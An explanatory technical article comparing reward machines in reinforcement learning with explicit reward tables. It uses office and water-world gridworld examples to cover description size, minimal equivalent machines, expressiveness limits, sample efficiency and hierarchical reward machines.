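# Reward machines compared with explicit reward tables: how much smaller they are, and how many samples their structure saves

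## What is a reward machine, and what would a reward table look like instead?

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that specifies the rewards in a reinforcement learning problem. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. A finite-state machine has a finite set of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. In a reward machine, the inputs are events such as "the agent has reached the coffee station", and the current state records how much of the task the agent has finished. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, for tasks in which the reward depends on what the agent did earlier.

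A table could hold the same rewards by listing a number for every situation the agent might meet. The machine may be much shorter than the table, and a learning algorithm with access to the machine's states and transitions may need much less experience to find a good way of acting. These two advantages are separate, because a shorter description doesn't help a learner that receives only the rewards.

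### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of environment states and a set A of actions. At each step the agent is in some state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). The word "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and the reward only on those two and the next state.

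A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 contributes 0.81 to the return on the third step but only about 0.66 on the fifth, so the agent gets a higher return by finishing early.

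At the outset the agent knows neither p nor r. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms for this situation, estimates a Q-value q(s, a) for every state and action: the expected return from taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. Once the agent has these values, the best policy is simply to pick the action with the highest one. The true Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

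q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max q(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Tabular Q-learning stores one estimate for each pair (s, a), and after every real step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what the step suggests:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ].

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. If s′ ends the episode, the target is just r. To keep exploring, the agent commonly takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best.

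Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning that it can learn the value of the optimal policy from experience that another policy generated. Its update uses the value of the best next action, whichever action the agent takes next, so it can learn even from random actions. The estimates converge to the true Q-values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

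### A reward that depends on the past

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an office gridworld as its running example. The agent moves in the four compass directions across a floor plan. Some cells have coffee stations, one has the mail, one is the office where deliveries go, and four are marked A, B, C and D. Several cells contain decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The environment state is the agent's location. One task gives a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without breaking a decoration.

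A cut-down map has four cells in a row: office, corridor, coffee station and decoration. The agent starts in the corridor and can move left or right. Moving left from the corridor into the office should earn 1 if the agent has already been to the coffee station and 0 if it has not. The state, action and next state are the same in both cases, so no function r(s, a, s′) can return both numbers, which makes the reward non-Markovian.

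A policy that depends only on the current cell has the same problem. In the corridor, the agent should go right before it has coffee and left afterwards, but such a policy can't distinguish the two situations. If the agent always goes right, it moves back and forth between the corridor and the coffee station forever, and if it always goes left, it never gets coffee. Choosing at random in the corridor works better, but even with the best odds, which are 50/50, the agent needs seven moves on average when three are enough.

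### The labelling function and the machine

A reward machine is defined over events and doesn't need the map. The designer first fixes a set P of propositions, the high-level events that matter to the task. For the coffee task, three are enough: c (at a coffee station), o (at the office) and d (on a decoration). A labelling function L maps each environment transition (s, a, s′) to a label, the set of propositions that hold there. A move into the office has the label {o}, and a move into the corridor has the empty label. In practice, L is a set of detectors that somebody has to build, and for now we assume they work.

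In the definition of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine over P, S and A has five parts:

- a finite set U of machine states;
- an initial state u₀ in U;
- a finite set F of terminal states, separate from U;
- a state-transition function δᵤ, which takes a machine state and a label and returns the next machine state, in U or F;
- a state-reward function δᵣ, which assigns to each machine state in U an ordinary reward function over transitions (s, a, s′).

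At each step, the full version of the machine outputs a reward function, and the agent receives that function's value on the transition it has just made. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ takes the machine state and the label and returns a number. The simple version is a special case of the full one because, for any labelling function, the designer can let the reward function at u return δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). A machine with a single state can express every Markovian reward. More states let the reward depend on the past, to the extent that a finite-state machine can distinguish one history from another.

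The coffee machine is a simple reward machine with two non-terminal states, u₀ ("no coffee yet") and u₁ ("carrying coffee"), and two terminal states, "delivered" and "broken". It moves from u₀ to u₁ on any label that contains c and not d, and from u₁ to "delivered" on any label that contains o and not d. From either non-terminal state, any label containing d leads to "broken", and all remaining labels leave the state unchanged. The transition to "delivered" gives reward 1, and all others give reward 0.

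Suppose that on the four-cell map the agent first wanders into the office, then goes for coffee and comes back:

| Step | Move | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | corridor to office | {o} | u₀, stays in u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | office to corridor | empty | u₀, stays in u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | corridor to coffee station | {c} | u₀, moves to u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | coffee station to corridor | empty | u₁, stays in u₁ | 0 |
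| 5 | corridor to office | {o} | u₁, moves to "delivered" | 1 |

Steps 1 and 5 are the same move with the same label. Only the machine state differs, and with it the reward.

An ordinary reward program would need most of this anyway. In *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, McIlraith (2021) writes the reward for another office task, visiting A, B, C and D in order, as a few lines of code with a global variable called count, which starts at 0 and goes up by one as the agent reaches A, B and C in turn. At D the program returns a reward of 1 and resets count to 0. The corresponding reward machine has four states, one for each value of count. It expresses count and the rules for updating it in a form that a learning algorithm can inspect. Toro Icarte and colleagues base their case for the whole approach on the fact that somebody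 has to program the reward function, even for a robot in the physical world. They argue that there is therefore less reason to hide it from the agent than to treat p as unknown.

Definitions of a reward machine differ, which affects how many states it has. The 2018 paper had no separate set of terminal states and drew the coffee machine with four states. Its labelling function took only the state the agent had reached as input, and its rewards were attached to pairs of machine states. Recent papers still use different definitions. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) includes one accepting and one rejecting state in U, while *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) keeps terminal states separate and attaches rewards to machine states and labels. The same coffee task therefore has |U| = 2 or |U| =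 4, depending on the convention. The smaller count is more useful for a learner because it has no decisions to make after the task ends.

### The same rewards as a table

Without a machine, the most literal way to write down a history-dependent reward is a history-indexed reward table, which has one row for every sequence of states and actions. On the four-cell map, one row would be "corridor, left, office: 0" and another would be "corridor, right, coffee station, left, corridor, left, office: 1". The five-step trajectory above needs its own row, and so does the version in which the agent visits the office twice before getting coffee.

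Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give an even smaller case. Their process has two states, s₀ and s₁, and a proposition that is true only in s₁. The agent earns a reward the first time the proposition becomes true and never again. The rewarded sequences are s₀s₁, s₀s₀s₁, s₀s₀s₀s₁, and so on without end. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, conclude that an explicit table is impossible for such rewards because there are infinitely many possible histories. They add that writing out the reward is cumbersome even when only finitely many histories earn anything. A fixed episode length H makes the table finite, but the number of rows grows exponentially with H.

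The other option is to enlarge the state until the reward becomes Markovian again. An augmented state is an environment state plus enough information about the past to determine the reward. For the coffee task, one extra bit recording whether the agent has coffee is enough until the episode ends. The table then has one row for going left from (corridor, no coffee), with reward 0, and another for going left from (corridor, coffee), with reward 1. In the example of Thiébaux and colleagues, the two original states become four, and only one of them gives the reward.

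The weak point of this approach is choosing the memory by hand, which Thiébaux and colleagues warn can be very difficult in general. Too little memory leaves the reward non-Markovian, and too much adds states for no benefit. A reward machine settles the choice because its current state is sufficient memory by construction. The augmented state is then the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state, and the table lists a reward for each combination of s, u, a and s′. This table gives exactly the same rewards as the machine, but it repeats for every cell what the machine records once per event. If the office had three doors, the table would need a separate entry for arriving with coffee through each of them, while the machine would still need only one arrow.

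### The product MDP

Pairing environment states with machine states gives more than a table of rewards. It gives a complete MDP, the product MDP or cross-product MDP. Its states are the pairs (s, u) and its actions are those of the original problem. When the agent takes action a in (s, u), the environment part moves to s′ with the old probability p(s′ | s, a), and the machine part moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). In symbols,

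p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward is the machine's output at u for that transition. Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there, and all later rewards are zero.

Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy over the pairs (s, u) earns the same expected discounted return in the product MDP as in the original problem. This is because p does not depend on u, and the current machine state and the label determine the next machine state. Each history of the original problem therefore corresponds to exactly one path through the pairs, with the same probability and the same rewards. A policy that is optimal in such an equivalent MDP is also optimal in the original problem, even among policies that use the full history; Brafman and colleagues state this as a theorem and credit it to work from 1996. The agent therefore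 needs to remember only u from its past to act optimally. In the corridor, it can now go right in u₀ and left in u₁, and it finishes in three moves.

The construction is older than the reward machine. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) expressed history-dependent rewards as formulas of a temporal logic, which can state that something held previously or has held ever since some event. They gave an algorithm that automatically turns a problem with such rewards into an equivalent ordinary MDP. Their *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997) describes the conversion as splitting each original state into several that differ in their relevant histories. This early work dealt with planning, where the solver knows the transition probabilities in advance and a smaller MDP mainly saves computing time. Reward machines were introduced in 2018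 to let an agent that does not know the probabilities exploit the structure of its reward while it learns them or learns to act without them.

### The structure-blind learner

The product MDP is an ordinary MDP, so any reinforcement learning algorithm will run on it. The simplest choice is tabular Q-learning, with one estimate q(s, u, a) for each pair (s, u) and action a. For large problems, a neural network that takes the pair as input replaces the table of estimates. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this the cross-product baseline, and methods that use the machine more fully are usually compared against it. The baseline treats each pair as just another state, without using the machine's structure, so nothing connects (corridor, u₀) with (corridor, u₁).

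The four-cell map shows how slowly the reward affects the estimates for earlier moves. All estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent repeats the five-step trajectory from the table. The first episode changes only one estimate, raising the value of going left from (corridor, u₁) to 0.5. The second raises the value of going left from (coffee station, u₁) to 0.225. Going right from (corridor, u₀), the move that fetches the coffee, gets a positive value only in the third episode, when it rises to about 0.1. Each episode extends the reward's effect back by one pair, so a real floor plan, with its much longer paths, would take many more episodes.

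A structure-blind learner largely wastes step 1 of each episode, because it counts the step as evidence about u₀ only. In that step the agent walks from the corridor into the office, which would have earned 1 if it had been carrying coffee. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, trace this waste to how the learner treats the transition probabilities of the product MDP. These split into an environment factor, which is the same for every machine state, and a machine factor, which is deterministic. A learner that ignores the split has to relearn the environment's behaviour for each machine state. An algorithm with access to δᵤ and δᵣ could work out what step 1 would have earned in u₁, and counterfactual experience replay builds on this.

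The baseline is still a fair comparison because it observes the current machine state, which gives it all the memory the task requires. It lacks only the rules that connect one machine state to the next. Comparing against an agent that sees only s would overstate the reward machine's advantage, because that agent often cannot represent a good policy at all. Alechina and Logan write in *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines, that the baseline agent cannot look ahead in the machine and finds out that a stage of the task is complete only when it happens to complete it. They judge that standard algorithms on the product MDP are often sufficient for relatively simple tasks, and that the larger savings come with tasks made up of many sub-tasks.

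Such comparisons measure sample efficiency, which is how few environment steps a learner needs to reach a given quality of policy. It matters most where steps are slow or expensive. Alechina and Logan mention that learning Atari games from the screen image takes tens of millions of steps, which is impractical for a robot. Sample efficiency does not account for computing time. A learner that updates its estimates for every machine state after each step does roughly |U| times as much updating as the baseline, but it may still be far more sample-efficient.

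## How much smaller is a reward machine than the table it replaces?

How much smaller a reward machine is depends on which table it replaces. The reduction in size grows exponentially with episode length if the table covers histories, but it is modest if the table covers augmented states, with an upper limit that depends on how many environment states share a label.

### Counting against histories

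A reward machine reads only labels, so the natural comparison is with a table that lists a reward for every sequence of labels. With k possible labels there are kⁿ sequences of length n, so a table for all lengths from 1 to H has k + k² + … + k^H rows. A simple reward machine stores the next machine state and the reward for each pair of machine state and label. With |U| machine states, it has |U|·k entries, however long the episode lasts.

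The office gridworld has eight events: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and the locations A to D. Each cell has at most one event, so only nine of the 2⁸ = 256 possible labels occur, one for each event plus the empty label. The reward machine for the coffee task has two non-terminal states, so it has 2 × 9 = 18 entries.

| Length n | Label sequences (9ⁿ) | Action sequences (4ⁿ) | Entries in the coffee machine |
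|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 81 | 16 | 18 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 18 |
| 10 | 3,486,784,401 | 1,048,576 | 18 |
| 20 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 |

The reward machine is shorter than the table for episodes of two or more steps, but longer for one-step episodes. When episodes can last ten steps, the table has about 3.5 billion rows for the ten-step sequences alone.

Most of those 3.5 billion sequences can never happen, because the agent moves one cell at a time and the marked cells are scattered across the floor. If the agent always starts in the same cell and its moves always succeed, its ten actions determine the whole history, so there are at most 4¹⁰ histories, or about a million. That is still some 58,000 times the size of the machine. The maximum is higher when moves can fail, as in the version of the office that Trapasso and colleagues use, where the agent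 sometimes slips to one side of the direction it chose. Each step then has up to 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of action and outcome, and ten steps allow up to 12¹⁰ histories, about 62 billion.

The figure of 18 depends on some choices about labels. *FORM* (2025), a paper on learning reward machines with first-order logic, treats every subset of the events as a possible label and assumes that there are far fewer labels than environment states. That assumption fails for the office, where the 256 subsets outnumber the 108 cells, but it holds if only the nine labels that occur are counted. A drawing of the coffee machine needs only six arrows instead of 18 entries, because one arrow can cover many labels. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) assumes that the empty label never changes the machine state, so blank cells need no transition entries. Such a machine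 cannot count steps across an empty floor, so a task with a deadline would need a clock event.

### When two histories can share a machine state

The machine can be this small because it merges histories that make no difference to later rewards. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) describes this as compressing the sequence of past events into a single state. Two label sequences h and h′ can be merged exactly when they are equivalent, meaning that for every non-empty label sequence w, the last step of w earns the same reward whether w follows h or h′.

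In the coffee task, the label sequences {o} and {A}{B} are equivalent because the agent still has to fetch the coffee in both cases, so every continuation earns the same rewards. The sequences {o} and {c} are not equivalent, because a further {o} earns 0 after {o} and 1 after {c}. If all rewards after the end of an episode count as zero, the infinitely many label sequences fall into three classes: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, and episode over. Deliveries and broken decorations belong to the same class because no more reward can be earned after either. One terminal state would therefore be enough, though the designer may want to keep the machine's two terminal states separate for readability.

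The classes are the states of a reward machine that starts in the class of the empty sequence. From the class of h, a label σ leads to the class of hσ and earns the reward of hσ. The next class and the reward are the same for every member of the class. If h and h′ are equivalent, so are hσ and h′σ, because putting σ in front of any continuation of hσ gives a continuation of h.

No correct machine can have fewer states than there are classes. If h and h′ lead to the same state of a correct machine, its output from then on depends only on the labels still to come, so h and h′ earn the same rewards in every continuation and are equivalent. Each reachable state therefore belongs to only one class.

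This is the reward version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which is about deterministic finite automata (DFAs). A DFA is a finite-state machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. Given a set of strings, two strings are equivalent if adding the same ending to both, including the empty ending, always gives two strings in the set or two outside it. By the theorem, some DFA accepts exactly that set if and only if there are finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such DFA has one state for each class.

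*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that every reward machine has an equivalent DFA with one more state. One such DFA reads pairs of label and reward. It makes the same transitions as the machine as long as each reward matches the machine's output, and moves to an extra rejecting state at the first one that doesn't.

A finite test can also show whether two machines describe the same infinite table. If they don't, there is a shortest sequence of labels on which their rewards differ. That sequence never takes the machines through the same pair of states twice, because cutting out the loop would give a shorter sequence on which they still differ. Its length is therefore at most the product of the two machines' numbers of states. For example, if two four-state machines for the coffee task agree on all sequences of up to 16 labels, they agree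 on every sequence.

### The smallest equivalent MDP

Thiébaux and colleagues prove a similar result for whole decision processes, in which the environment limits which histories can occur. They start from a process whose reward depends on the history of states and look for the smallest equivalent ordinary MDP. In an equivalent MDP, each state is a copy of one original state, with the same actions and transition probabilities, and every history that can occur earns the same rewards as in the original process.

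Their solution is the canonical equivalent MDP, whose states are classes of feasible histories. Two histories are in the same class if they end in the same environment state and earn the same reward now and after every feasible continuation. When an action takes the environment to s′, the new MDP moves from the class of the current history to the class of that history extended by s′, with the original probability of reaching s′.

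To prove that the canonical MDP is minimal, the paper compares it with an arbitrary equivalent MDP, M. Each history leads to exactly one state of M, because each copy of an original state has only one successor copy for each possible s′. Two histories that lead to the same state of M have the same possible futures, with the same rewards, so they belong to the same class. Each reachable state of M therefore corresponds to one class, and every class has at least one such state, so M has at least as many states as the canonical MDP. M is minimal exactly when all its states are reachable and no two copies of the same original state have identical rewards in every feasible future. It is then the canonical MDP with its states renamed.

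The two-state example from the same paper, with a reward the first time the process reaches s₁, has four classes:

- in s₀, with no reward so far;
- in s₁ for the first time;
- back in s₀ after the reward;
- in s₁ again after the reward.

Four states is the minimum if rewards are attached to states, as they are in this paper. A simple reward machine attaches rewards to transitions, so it gives the reward for the first visit to s₁ on the transition into s₁. Once the process is in s₁, the first visit has the same future as every later one, so three reachable pairs of environment state and machine state are enough. Toro Icarte and colleagues note more generally that, for machines that output numbers, a Mealy machine (with outputs on transitions) sometimes needs fewer states than a Moore machine (with outputs on states).

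The canonical MDP can also be smaller than the product of S and U, because it leaves out futures that the environment rules out. The product pairs every cell with every machine state, including pairs that never occur. In the office, for example, the agent is never at a coffee station in u₀ unless the episode starts there. Other pairs do occur but can be merged because they lead to the same future rewards. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a process that gives a reward whenever q is true and p was true two steps earlier. Once p is true and q is false, no action can make q true again, so the minimal MDP no longer records when p held. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gretton, Price and Thiébaux, 2003) says that a reward the agent can earn only once needs at most one extra bit of memory per state.

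Finding these savings requires a search through the environment's possible futures. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, blind minimality, which compares histories over all continuations, whether or not the environment allows them. In their experiments, working with the blind-minimal MDP often took less computing time than finding the truly minimal one. Similarly, a designer who writes a reward machine without a map of the environment can merge only histories that are equivalent on every map.

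### Most rewards have no small machine

The coffee task compresses well because it has few classes. For episodes of bounded length, some machine always exists, since it can have a separate state for every label sequence so far. For sequences of up to n labels, that machine has 1 + k + … + kⁿ⁻¹ states and k times as many entries, so it has as many entries as the history table has rows. A counting argument shows that for most rewards, no machine is much smaller than this.

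If an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at the end of a sequence of exactly n labels, and there are k possible labels, then there are kⁿ sequences and 2^(kⁿ) different reward functions. A machine with m states has km entries, and each entry has m choices of next state and two choices of reward, so there are (2m)^(km) such machines. Many of them describe the same reward function, so this number is an upper limit on how many reward functions have a machine with m states or fewer.

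With two labels, there are 16 sequences of length four and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 reward functions that assign one of two values to each sequence. There are only 6⁶ = 46,656 three-state machines, so at least 18,880 of these reward functions need four or more states.

The gap is much wider for a problem the size of the office. With k labels and n steps, machines with m states can represent every possible reward table only if km·log₂(2m) is at least kⁿ. For nine labels and ten steps, this requires about 15.6 million states and 140 million entries. The machine has 25 times fewer entries than the table has rows, but each entry takes about 25 bits, nearly all of them to name the next state, while each row takes one bit. Both therefore take about 3.5 billion bits.

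This is the typical case, not only the worst one. For any given size at least ten bits shorter than the table, there are at most 2^(kⁿ − 10) machines, so machines of that size can describe at most one reward in 1,024.

The same counting argument applies to every other notation, because there are always fewer short descriptions than reward functions. Reward machines are useful because the rewards people want are far from typical. A request for coffee, for example, divides the possible histories into only a few stages. However, a short request can still need a large machine, since some temporal logic formulas require a number of states exponential in the formula's length.

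### Rewards that no finite machine can express

If episodes can be arbitrarily long, some rewards can't be expressed by any reward machine, however large. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine can express a reward if all that matters about the history is which of a finite set of regular expressions it matches. Regular expressions are patterns that combine sequence, choice and repetition. Their example of a reward that no machine can express is one that depends on how many times the agent has reached a certain state.

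A reward machine can still count up to a fixed number. It can reward the third coffee by using one state for each number of coffees so far, and it can distinguish odd from even with two states. A finite machine cannot keep an unlimited count, because the number of classes is then infinite. Thiébaux and colleagues mention a reward for taking equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right. In that case, i steps to the right earn the reward only after exactly i steps to the left. Histories with different numbers of steps to the left are therefore in different classes, and a finite machine has too few states to separate them all.

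No finite machine can represent this reward for episodes of unlimited length, but a small one is enough for any fixed length H. It only has to track the difference between the two counts, which lies between −H and H, so it needs at most 2H + 1 states, or 21 for episodes of ten steps. The designer has to extend the machine each time H increases. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pushdown automata for such rewards. These add a stack to the finite set of states, and the stack can store a count of any size.

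Finite reward machines can express some rewards that the temporal logic in the early planning papers cannot. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a reward for an even number of states in which p always holds. A reward machine needs three states for it: one for an even number so far, one for an odd number so far, and one for when p has failed. Even so, almost all rewards over unbounded histories have no finite machine that expresses them, because there are only countably many finite machines with 0/1 rewards but uncountably many 0/1 rewards over unbounded label sequences.

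A simple reward machine cannot distinguish two transitions that have the same label. One task from Trapasso and colleagues has two coffee makers, and a delivery earns 1,000 with coffee from one and 1 with coffee from the other. If both coffee makers triggered the same "coffee" event, no simple reward machine could express this reward, however many states it had, so the designer has to give each coffee maker its own label.

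### Counting against augmented states

A table over augmented states already includes the machine state, so it doesn't grow with the length of the episode. A reward machine is smaller than this table only because it avoids repeating entries across cells and actions, and how much smaller depends on how the designer indexes the table.

The standard office map has 108 cells (12 by 9), and the agent has four actions. The most familiar way to index a reward table is by environment state, machine state and action, as in a Q-table. For the coffee task, which has two machine states, this gives 108 × 2 × 4 = 864 entries. The table is exact if each action in a given cell always leads to the same next cell. If the agent can slip, each entry has to be an average over the possible next cells, which is how Lin and Zhang define the reward of the product MDP. These averages depend on the transition probabilities,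 so the designer would need to know those probabilities before filling in the table.

Indexing the table by the machine state and the next cell avoids this problem. Trapasso and colleagues observe that the history-dependent part of the reward doesn't depend on the previous cell or the action once the new cell is known. The table then has 2 × 108 = 216 entries. The reward machine has 18 entries, but it also needs the labelling function, which as a plain table has one label for each of the 108 cells, bringing the total to 126.

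The water world, another test environment of Toro Icarte and colleagues, includes a task that needs a larger reward machine. The agent moves among coloured balls and must touch red then green, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow, with the three pairs in any order. Each pair can be untouched, half done or done, which makes 3³ = 27 combinations. The task is complete in only one of them, leaving 26 non-terminal states. A similar task in the office environment might require A then B, C then D, and coffee then office.

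| Description | Coffee task, 2 machine states | Three errands, 26 machine states |
|---|---|---|
| Table by cell, machine state and action | 864 | 11,232 |
| Table by machine state and next cell | 216 | 2,808 |
| Reward machine alone | 18 | 234 |
| Reward machine and labelling table | 126 | 342 |

Without the labelling table, the machine is 48 times smaller than the table indexed by cell, machine state and action, and 12 times smaller than the table indexed by machine state and next cell. Both ratios are the same for 2 machine states as for 26, because |U| cancels out and leaves |S||A|/k and |S|/k. Including the labelling table lowers these ratios to 6.9 and 1.7 for the coffee task, and to about 33 and 8 for the three errands. More machine states would bring them closer to 48 and 12, but never above those values.

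The reward machine is therefore smaller than the table over augmented states because cells share labels. If every cell had its own label, the machine would have one entry for each combination of machine state and next cell, which is the 216-entry table. Trapasso and colleagues define their automaton this way, using environment states as its input symbols.

Larger environments widen the gap. In the water world the positions and velocities of the balls are real numbers, so no table can list the states, while the machine is the same size as it would be on a grid. For the same reason, the labelling function has to be a program that detects when the agent touches a ball, and any full comparison should include the length of that program.

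Counting rows can also exaggerate how much description augmented states need. In the table by machine state and next cell, the coffee task has only one non-zero reward for each office cell. A designer could list only the non-zero rewards and declare the rest to be zero, but would still have to write the rule for updating the machine state. In their 1997 method, Bacchus and colleagues avoid listing rows. They add a true-or-false variable for each relevant fact about the past and write the rewards and transitions as decision trees that test only the variables that matter. Each new variable doubles the number of augmented states but adds only itself and its trees to the description.

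### What stays large

A shorter reward description does not reduce the number of values the agent has to learn. The Q-table still has |S||U||A| entries, which is 864 for the coffee task and 11,232 for the three errands. Reward entries repeat across cells because most cells have no event, but Q-values vary with how far the agent still has to go. Going left from the corridor has one value with coffee and another without, and both differ from the values of going left elsewhere. QRM, the 2018 method with one value function per machine state, splits this table into |U| smaller ones with the same total number of entries.

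However, a reward machine can make a learned model of the environment much smaller. R-Max, an algorithm that estimates transition probabilities and then plans with them, stores on the order of |S|²|A||U|² numbers when it runs on the product MDP. Trapasso and colleagues store the environment's transitions once and the machine's transitions separately, which takes on the order of |S|²|A| + |S||U| numbers. For a 15 × 15 map with four actions and eight machine states, that reduces the model from about 13 million numbers to about 204,000. Their method still stores a full Q-table, which has 7,200 entries in this example.

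The number of machine states can also be a poor guide to the size of the machine. All the machine counts above are for simple reward machines. In the full version, each machine state outputs a reward function. As a plain table, one such function on the office map has 108 × 4 × 108 = 46,656 entries, so a two-state machine could contain 93,312 entries. A one-state machine for a Markovian reward may contain the original reward table.

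Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the number of reward functions by attaching them to machine states instead of to the transitions between states, as in their 2018 definition. A reward function can be short even when the equivalent table would be infinite. In their experiments with a simulated running robot, the reward includes a penalty that grows with the square of the forces on the robot's six joints. No table could list every penalty because the forces are real numbers, but a one-line formula can compute them.

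## When is the reward machine itself large?

A reward machine needs a separate state for each class of histories that share the same future rewards. Some tasks that take one sentence to describe have thousands of such classes. Researchers have extended the reward machine with subroutines, variables, counters and stacks to shorten the description of these tasks, but the learner may still have to distinguish just as many situations.

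### Tasks that need many states

A reward machine for collecting n different items in any order needs 2ⁿ states, one for each set of items the agent may already have. No two sets can share a state. If one set contains an item that another lacks, collecting everything missing from the first set completes the task for the first but leaves the second without that item. Ten items require 1,024 states, of which 1,023 are non-terminal. In the office gridworld, with 108 cells and four actions, the Q-table would have 441,936 entries. The machine still merges many histories, because the agent can collect ten items in 3,628,800 orders.

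Counting requires fewer stages. A reward for the k-th coffee has k + 1 stages, from no coffees to k, all of them necessary because each leaves a different number of coffees to go. The number of stages grows linearly in k but exponentially in the number of digits needed to write k, so "the 1,000th coffee" needs 1,001 stages. If the task requires k of each of m kinds of item, in any order, the separate counts multiply to give (k + 1)^m stages.

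The water-world task with three ordered pairs of balls, which has 27 stages, lies between these extremes. So does a task with two sequences of three balls, which has 4² = 16 stages because the agent can have touched zero to three balls of each sequence. All the tasks in this table involve six balls of different colours, and the less the task says about their order, the more stages the machine has to distinguish:

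| Task with six balls | Stages, including completion |
|---|---|
| One sequence of six | 7 |
| Two sequences of three | 4² = 16 |
| Three sequences of two | 3³ = 27 |
| Six balls in any order | 2⁶ = 64 |

A delay can remove the machine's size advantage. Suppose the agent earns a reward at every step that comes exactly n steps after an event a. The machine has to store whether a held at each of the last n steps, so there are 2ⁿ possible records. If two records differ at some step, the rewards will differ once that step is n steps in the past, so each record needs its own state. For n = 10 and two labels (a or not a), the machine has 1,024 states and 2,048 entries, while a table listing the reward for each record of the last ten labels has only 1,024 rows. If the agent instead earns a reward whenever a held at any time in the last n steps, the machine needs only n + 1 states, because only the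 most recent a matters.

A designer who writes rewards in temporal logic may not notice this growth. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* notes that a designer can write a reward in a variant of linear temporal logic and compile it into a reward machine. A formula for "a held n steps ago" needs only n nested uses of the operator "previously", but the machine has 2ⁿ states. The gap can be even larger. Suppose a panel of n lights shows a series of patterns and then, at the end of the episode, a test pattern, and the agent earns a reward if the test pattern has appeared before. A formula of length proportional to n can express this with the condition that, at some earlier time, each light was on if and only if it is on in the test pattern. The machine has to record which of the 2ⁿ patterns have appeared, because any two different sets of patterns give different rewards for some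 test. It therefore needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is more than four billion for five lights.

All these machines are large because a finite-state machine needs a separate state for every combination of facts. The richer machines store some of the facts separately, in counters, a stack or other storage. A machine's full memory at any moment, called its configuration, is its current state plus the contents of that storage. A richer machine can have a short description and many configurations, but it needs at least as many configurations as there are classes of histories.

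### Hierarchies of reward machines

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) lets one reward machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. Each edge names a machine to call and a condition that must hold when the call begins. When the called machine reaches an accepting state, control returns to the caller, which moves to the state at the end of the edge. Ordinary edges call a trivial machine that returns at once. A call stack records where to resume, and no machine may call itself, even indirectly. The height of a machine is the largest number of nested calls it can make, counting the call to the trivial machine.

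One of their tasks is to make a book in CraftWorld, a gridworld in which the agent makes things by visiting locations in the right order. The top machine calls a machine for paper and a machine for leather, in either order, and then waits for one more event. Once one of the called machines has made its first transition, events that matter only to the other have no effect until the machine in progress finishes, so the hierarchy describes a slightly stricter task. Written this way, two sequences of three balls in the water world would have 12 stages instead of 16, because the agent can't be partway through both sequences at once.

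Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, one that makes no calls except to the trivial machine. The proof builds the flat machine from the bottom up, replacing each calling edge with a fresh copy of the called machine. The copy's initial and accepting states merge with the two ends of the edge, and its first transitions gain the condition on the call. If the called machine can return to its initial state, the proof first duplicates that state so that the condition applies only once.

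The flat machine is large because it includes a copy of the called machine for every call. Suppose each level of a hierarchy has one machine with three states in a row, joined by two edges. In the lowest machine, the edges wait for a and then b. At every other level, both edges call the machine below. If the flat version of one level has m states, the flat version of the next has 3 + 2(m − 2) = 2m − 1, because each of the two edges gains a copy of the machine below, minus that machine's first and last states. The flat machine therefore has 2^h + 1 states at height h (3, 5, 9 and so on), while the hierarchy has only 3h. At height 10, the task is simply to see a and then b 512 times in a row. The hierarchy counts these repetitions with 30 states, while the flat machine needs 1,025.

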